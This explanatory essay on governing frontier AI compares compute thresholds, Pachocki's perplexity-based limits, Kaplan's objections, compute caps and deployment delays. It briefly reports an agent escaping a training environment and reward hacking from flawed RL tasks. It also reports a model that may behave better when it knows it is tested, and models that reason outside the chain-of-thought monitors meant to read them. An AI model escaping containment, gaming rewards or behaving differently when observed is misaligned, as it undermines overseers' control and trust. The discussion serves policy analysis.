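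An inspector can check the amount of training compute from the hardware. Suppose a company trains on 25,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them 40 percent busy. Together they do 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days and 10²⁶ in about 116. The inspector needs the number of chips, the dates and a utilisation figure, but doesn't need to know what the model can do.

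Legislators could accept such a crude measure because larger training runs had reliably produced better models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the laws then being written largely depended on this pattern continuing, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. The compute a model uses to answer a customer's question does not count towards any of the three thresholds.

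Better algorithms also make a compute threshold less effective over time. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, and less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. This can happen even if no company tries to evade the threshold, because companies already want to train efficiently.

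### The Claude models below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people overestimate how much compute the company uses for training. According to him, "most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases considerably fewer. backslashN (2026) quotes the statement in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* and adds that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. California's SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so those models fall below the law's compute threshold.

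The disclosure changes little in Europe. A model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations is still above the European threshold, and the Commission could designate a strong model that fell below it. The European count also includes computing used to create synthetic training data, which may raise the total for some models.

The models McCandlish described are not frontier models under California or New York law. Anthropic would not have to publish California's report when it released one, though it may choose to. It still needs a safety framework if it has trained any model above the threshold, as the word "most" suggests it has, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models. Vladimir Nesov guesses in the same thread that the larger Mythos and Fable models are above 10²⁶ and several Opus models are below it.

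A leading developer could eventually fall outside the American laws altogether. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a company might stay at the frontier without any training run using more than 10²⁶ operations, even with no limit on the pace of its research. This is from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both men's statements.

Since June, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes it trains more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, and he wants the law to consider a model's abilities and the speed of AI-assisted research as well. If efficiency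 triples every year, a tenfold cut would help for only about two years. The new threshold would also cover models as old as GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train.

The consequences may be worse for international agreements. Under a proposal called Plan A, developers would publish their algorithmic advances, and governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If strong models need less compute than Plan A assumes, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner, and backslashN suspects they already are or soon will be. Nesov is less alarmed. He supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that this year's improvements have cut the requirement to a third. A secret project would then still need 10²⁶ operations to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. Both are guessing, since Anthropic has not published figures for individual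 models.

### Pachocki's common limits

Better algorithms should not weaken a limit on pretraining loss as they do a limit on compute, because they lower the loss even if the compute stays the same. This is part of the case for Pachocki's 22 November proposal that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). Developers would promise not to go past each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

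Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects these monitors to become less reliable as loss falls. By the time anyone first uses a model in the next range of loss, he also wants there to be shared norms for testing models and for challenging companies' safety arguments about them.

The limits are tiered, and each has its own condition for going further. As under the ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence, the developer has to provide the evidence, and the limit stays in place if there is no agreement. The limits would also take effect early, because a company can forecast a model's loss from smaller runs and measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

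These limits might be needed soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The company's best unreleased model in November had a loss of 0.732. If developers set the first limit at 0.70, the top of the range in which Pachocki expects new transformative abilities, OpenAI would reach it in two and a half months at the new rate. At the old rate, it would have had almost a year and a half to agree on a milestone and meet it.

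Pachocki doesn't propose a number, though, and has no obvious way to choose one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself named: loss is hard to compare between companies, it is remote from tests that anyone can act on, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

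### Altman and Brockman's version

On 30 November Altman and Brockman turned the idea into a company position. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles in their essay. The first is that limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", and would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

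The essay also offers evidence that OpenAI will accept a competitive disadvantage for safety. It states that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. Like the August pause, this one followed an incident, so it is little evidence that OpenAI would stop at a preset compute or loss limit when nothing had gone wrong.

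The essay leaves most parts of a working commitment incomplete. It offers a candidate measure and allows for the limits to evolve, but Constantin points out that it names no first limit, no one to verify compliance and no penalty for a company that breaks the rules. It leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, without a procedure for doing so. Altman has suggested that talks on perplexity could build on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies agreed to develop safety standards. For now, OpenAI has made no promise that limits how low its training loss can go.

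### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed Pachocki's figures, published Anthropic's loss curve in return, and called loss an excellent research tool. He also agreed that AI must not improve itself recursively without human oversight. But he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

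Training loss measures only the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can make a model much more capable without changing the loss of the model it started from. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
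| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost exactly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, which is more than a year of progress at the leading models' recent pace. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Any loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

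These examples all come from the period when companies were first learning to train reasoning models, so they may overstate how much progress a loss limit would miss in the future. Ivanov's estimate is more general. If it holds for the leading companies as well as open-weight models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

Kaplan's objection is decisive against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed "perplexity and other measurements" and had named the same weakness. How much weight the other measurements should have is an open question, though OpenAI's record suggests a lot. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between the two models.

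### Making a model look worse

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that companies can raise a model's measured loss without making the finished model any less useful. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or test the model on text in a format it isn't used to. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company loses almost nothing by recording a higher one.

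A company could meet a limit on training loss by slightly sabotaging its model. Suppose the model's average loss is 0.69 and the limit forbids anything below 0.70. The company alters the model so that, for one token in every thousand, it gives the correct token a probability of one in a billion. The loss on that token is −ln(0.000000001), or about 20.7, which raises the average by about 0.02. The model's loss is now about 0.71, within the limit, though it predicts the other 999 tokens as well as before.

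In a blunter example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z can still be extremely capable, but its loss is infinite on any text that contains one. They think auditors would notice tricks like these by reading the training code and data, or by briefly retraining the model to recover what the company had hidden. But if a company adopts a new training objective, such as predicting several tokens at once, for good technical reasons, its models' loss may rise, and it is unclear whether that counts as cheating.

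Loss can also mislead when nobody is trying to manipulate it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because greater confidence raises the penalty for errors. For example, suppose two models each choose between two options. The first is right 80 percent of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.9, so its average loss is 0.54. The second is right 85 percent of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.99, so its average loss is 0.70. A limit that bars models with a loss below 0.60 would stop the first model and allow the second, even though the second is more accurate.

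Kaplan argues that a capability index is harder to manipulate downwards, because a company has to make its product worse or lie. This is a good argument for models on sale, but a weaker one for internal models, which have no customers. A company can also always get a low score for a strong model by testing it badly.

### Pushing work into reinforcement learning

The third drawback is that companies that could not lower their loss any further would probably take a smaller, cheaper base model and put it through much more reinforcement learning. They could even move ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where the limit would not apply.

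Kaplan thinks this route is riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, simulated tasks that reward a model for success. If a task rewards the wrong thing, heavy training on it teaches the model to pursue a high score instead of what its developers wanted. According to 机器之心, he links flawed environments to some recently reported incidents.

He also published automated audit scores for four Claude models that had the same training after pretraining. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. The scores fell as the base models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If stronger base models learn good behaviour more easily, a limit on pretraining could make the finished models less safe.

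Four models from one company are weak evidence for that, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to show awareness that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaves better when observed. A fair test would vary the base model and the amount of reinforcement learning separately.

OpenAI worries about the opposite risk. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors with less to read. Kaplan concedes this and acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He answers that better pretraining also produces better monitors. That may be true of monitors that watch what a model does, but better monitors of written reasoning don't help if the model has stopped writing it down. Neither company has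 published data that can settle which risk is greater.

### Loss per token and loss per character

Companies need a common unit before they can share a limit on loss, because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose the next word in a passage is "unhappiness". One model treats the word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8. Another divides it into "un", "happi" and "ness", and gives each piece a probability of 1/2. The second model's probability for the whole word is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, so the two models have predicted the word equally well.

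| | One token | Three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on the word | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Loss per token | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| Loss per character (11 characters) | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Companies choose how many tokens a text contains but not how many characters, so only the per-character figures are comparable.

A per-token limit on training loss could be far stricter for one company than for another. Suppose OpenAI's tokens average 4 characters and a rival's average 3.2. A limit of 0.70 per token is then 0.175 per character for OpenAI but 0.219 for the rival. The rival would have to stop at the equivalent of 0.875 per OpenAI token, about the level of GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. A limit of 0.175 per character would stop both companies at the same point.

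Davidmanheim reports that OpenAI employees quickly replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The adjustment is easy, but Davidmanheim objected that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting. The problem may also affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures do not correct for this. If the newer method produces fewer tokens, the published figures understate the improvement between those models.

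Even with a common unit, companies would need to measure loss on the same text for their results to be comparable. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code, which no rival can use. Anthropic uses different data and units, and its figures run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan notes that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble one dataset for every company. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a model trained on it would have an artificially low loss.

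### Kaplan's alternative measures

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and track three other things: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how involved people remain. Anthropic has begun to publish related figures. *Anthropic's Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI does, oversight of AI agents, and compute allocation.

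The measures complement each other because the ones that come earliest are the least informative.

| Measure | When the developer knows it | What it can miss | A way around a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better algorithms and data | Train more efficiently |
| Pretraining loss | During the first stage | Reinforcement learning | Raise the measured loss |
| Capability index | After training | Skills outside the tests | Test the model badly |
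| Speed-up of AI research | After months of use | Sudden changes | Dispute what caused the speed-up |

A company that used only the last two measures would know more about the danger, but only after building the model. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was very uncertain, so a limit on research speed would also need a wide margin. Kaplan does not give numerical limits for any of his measures, so his proposal is no closer to a binding commitment than OpenAI's.

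He does say who would do the measuring. Both companies have promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's who could test models before release. This access matters because the strongest models are unreleased. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. At 14 points a year, the difference is about six months of progress. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the internal model, which was the most useful one for building the next model.

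### Compute caps and deployment delays

Some researchers would limit the work that produces new models instead of the models themselves. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's total compute that goes to improving capabilities. The company would log and classify every computing job and publish the totals, for instance every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one of the paper's examples, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute, and serving customers takes 51 percent.

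This cap uses compute differently from the laws. A company can avoid a limit on a single training run by finding a better algorithm, but the cap restricts the experiments it needs to find one. Kaplan's account supports this approach, since he regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research even though the size of one run no longer indicates capability.

The difficulty is deciding which work counts. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but admit that they cannot define the boundary precisely. A company could also mislabel its experiments or run them on someone else's computers. Dean and Larsen estimate that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to cheat, but nobody has tested this on a laboratory. Efficiency gains would eventually weaken this limit too. If each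 unit of compute produced 3.3 times as much research as before, a laboratory could do as much with 20 percent of its compute as it once did with 66 percent.

A deployment delay makes a company wait after it finishes training a model. Delays before release give outsiders time to test the model and prepare defences. Delays before internal use also slow the feedback into AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a delay of the second kind, a pause of some days before a new model starts working on AI capabilities, and Kaplan supports it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes this pause in a wider plan for legislation, along with "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement.

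If a laboratory needs 60 days to build each new model with the help of the last one, and must wait 14 days before using it, each cycle takes 74 days and progress is 19 percent slower. If AI shortens the building time to 20 days, the same wait slows progress by 41 percent. A fixed delay therefore slows progress by a larger percentage as AI speeds up the work, and nobody has to measure capability to apply it. These figures are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

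According to 机器之心, Anthropic has also promised to delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and the security of its model weights. At 14 index points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, and the delay probably sacrifices less than that because reinforcement learning on existing models can continue. The sacrifice is modest, but embedded evaluators can check that the delay lasts at least six weeks.

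Any of these limits can let progress build up and take effect later. If OpenAI stopped at a given loss for six months while its researchers kept improving their methods at the current rate, it could then cut its loss by about 0.08 in one step. A limit meant to slow gradual progress would then have produced a jump roughly as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A thief who stole the unused methods could make the same jump earlier. Compute caps have a similar problem if a company moves its chips back to research all at once, and delays leave finished models ready for later use.

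Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because the delay would give people more time and the companies might lift the limit gradually. They would prefer a limit that also restricted research into better training methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, is more sceptical of limits on models and prefers compute caps, with deployment delays as a second choice. He doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. That is also a problem for Pachocki's milestones, since a new kind of monitor might pass every available test and still fail to detect something important.

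Delays avoid that problem by ending on a known date, but they also need a known starting date. Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic now continue pretraining existing models, so a model may never be clearly finished. An agreement could instead start the delay whenever a company wants employees or AI agents to use a new version, and exempt small security fixes so that the company has no reason to postpone them.
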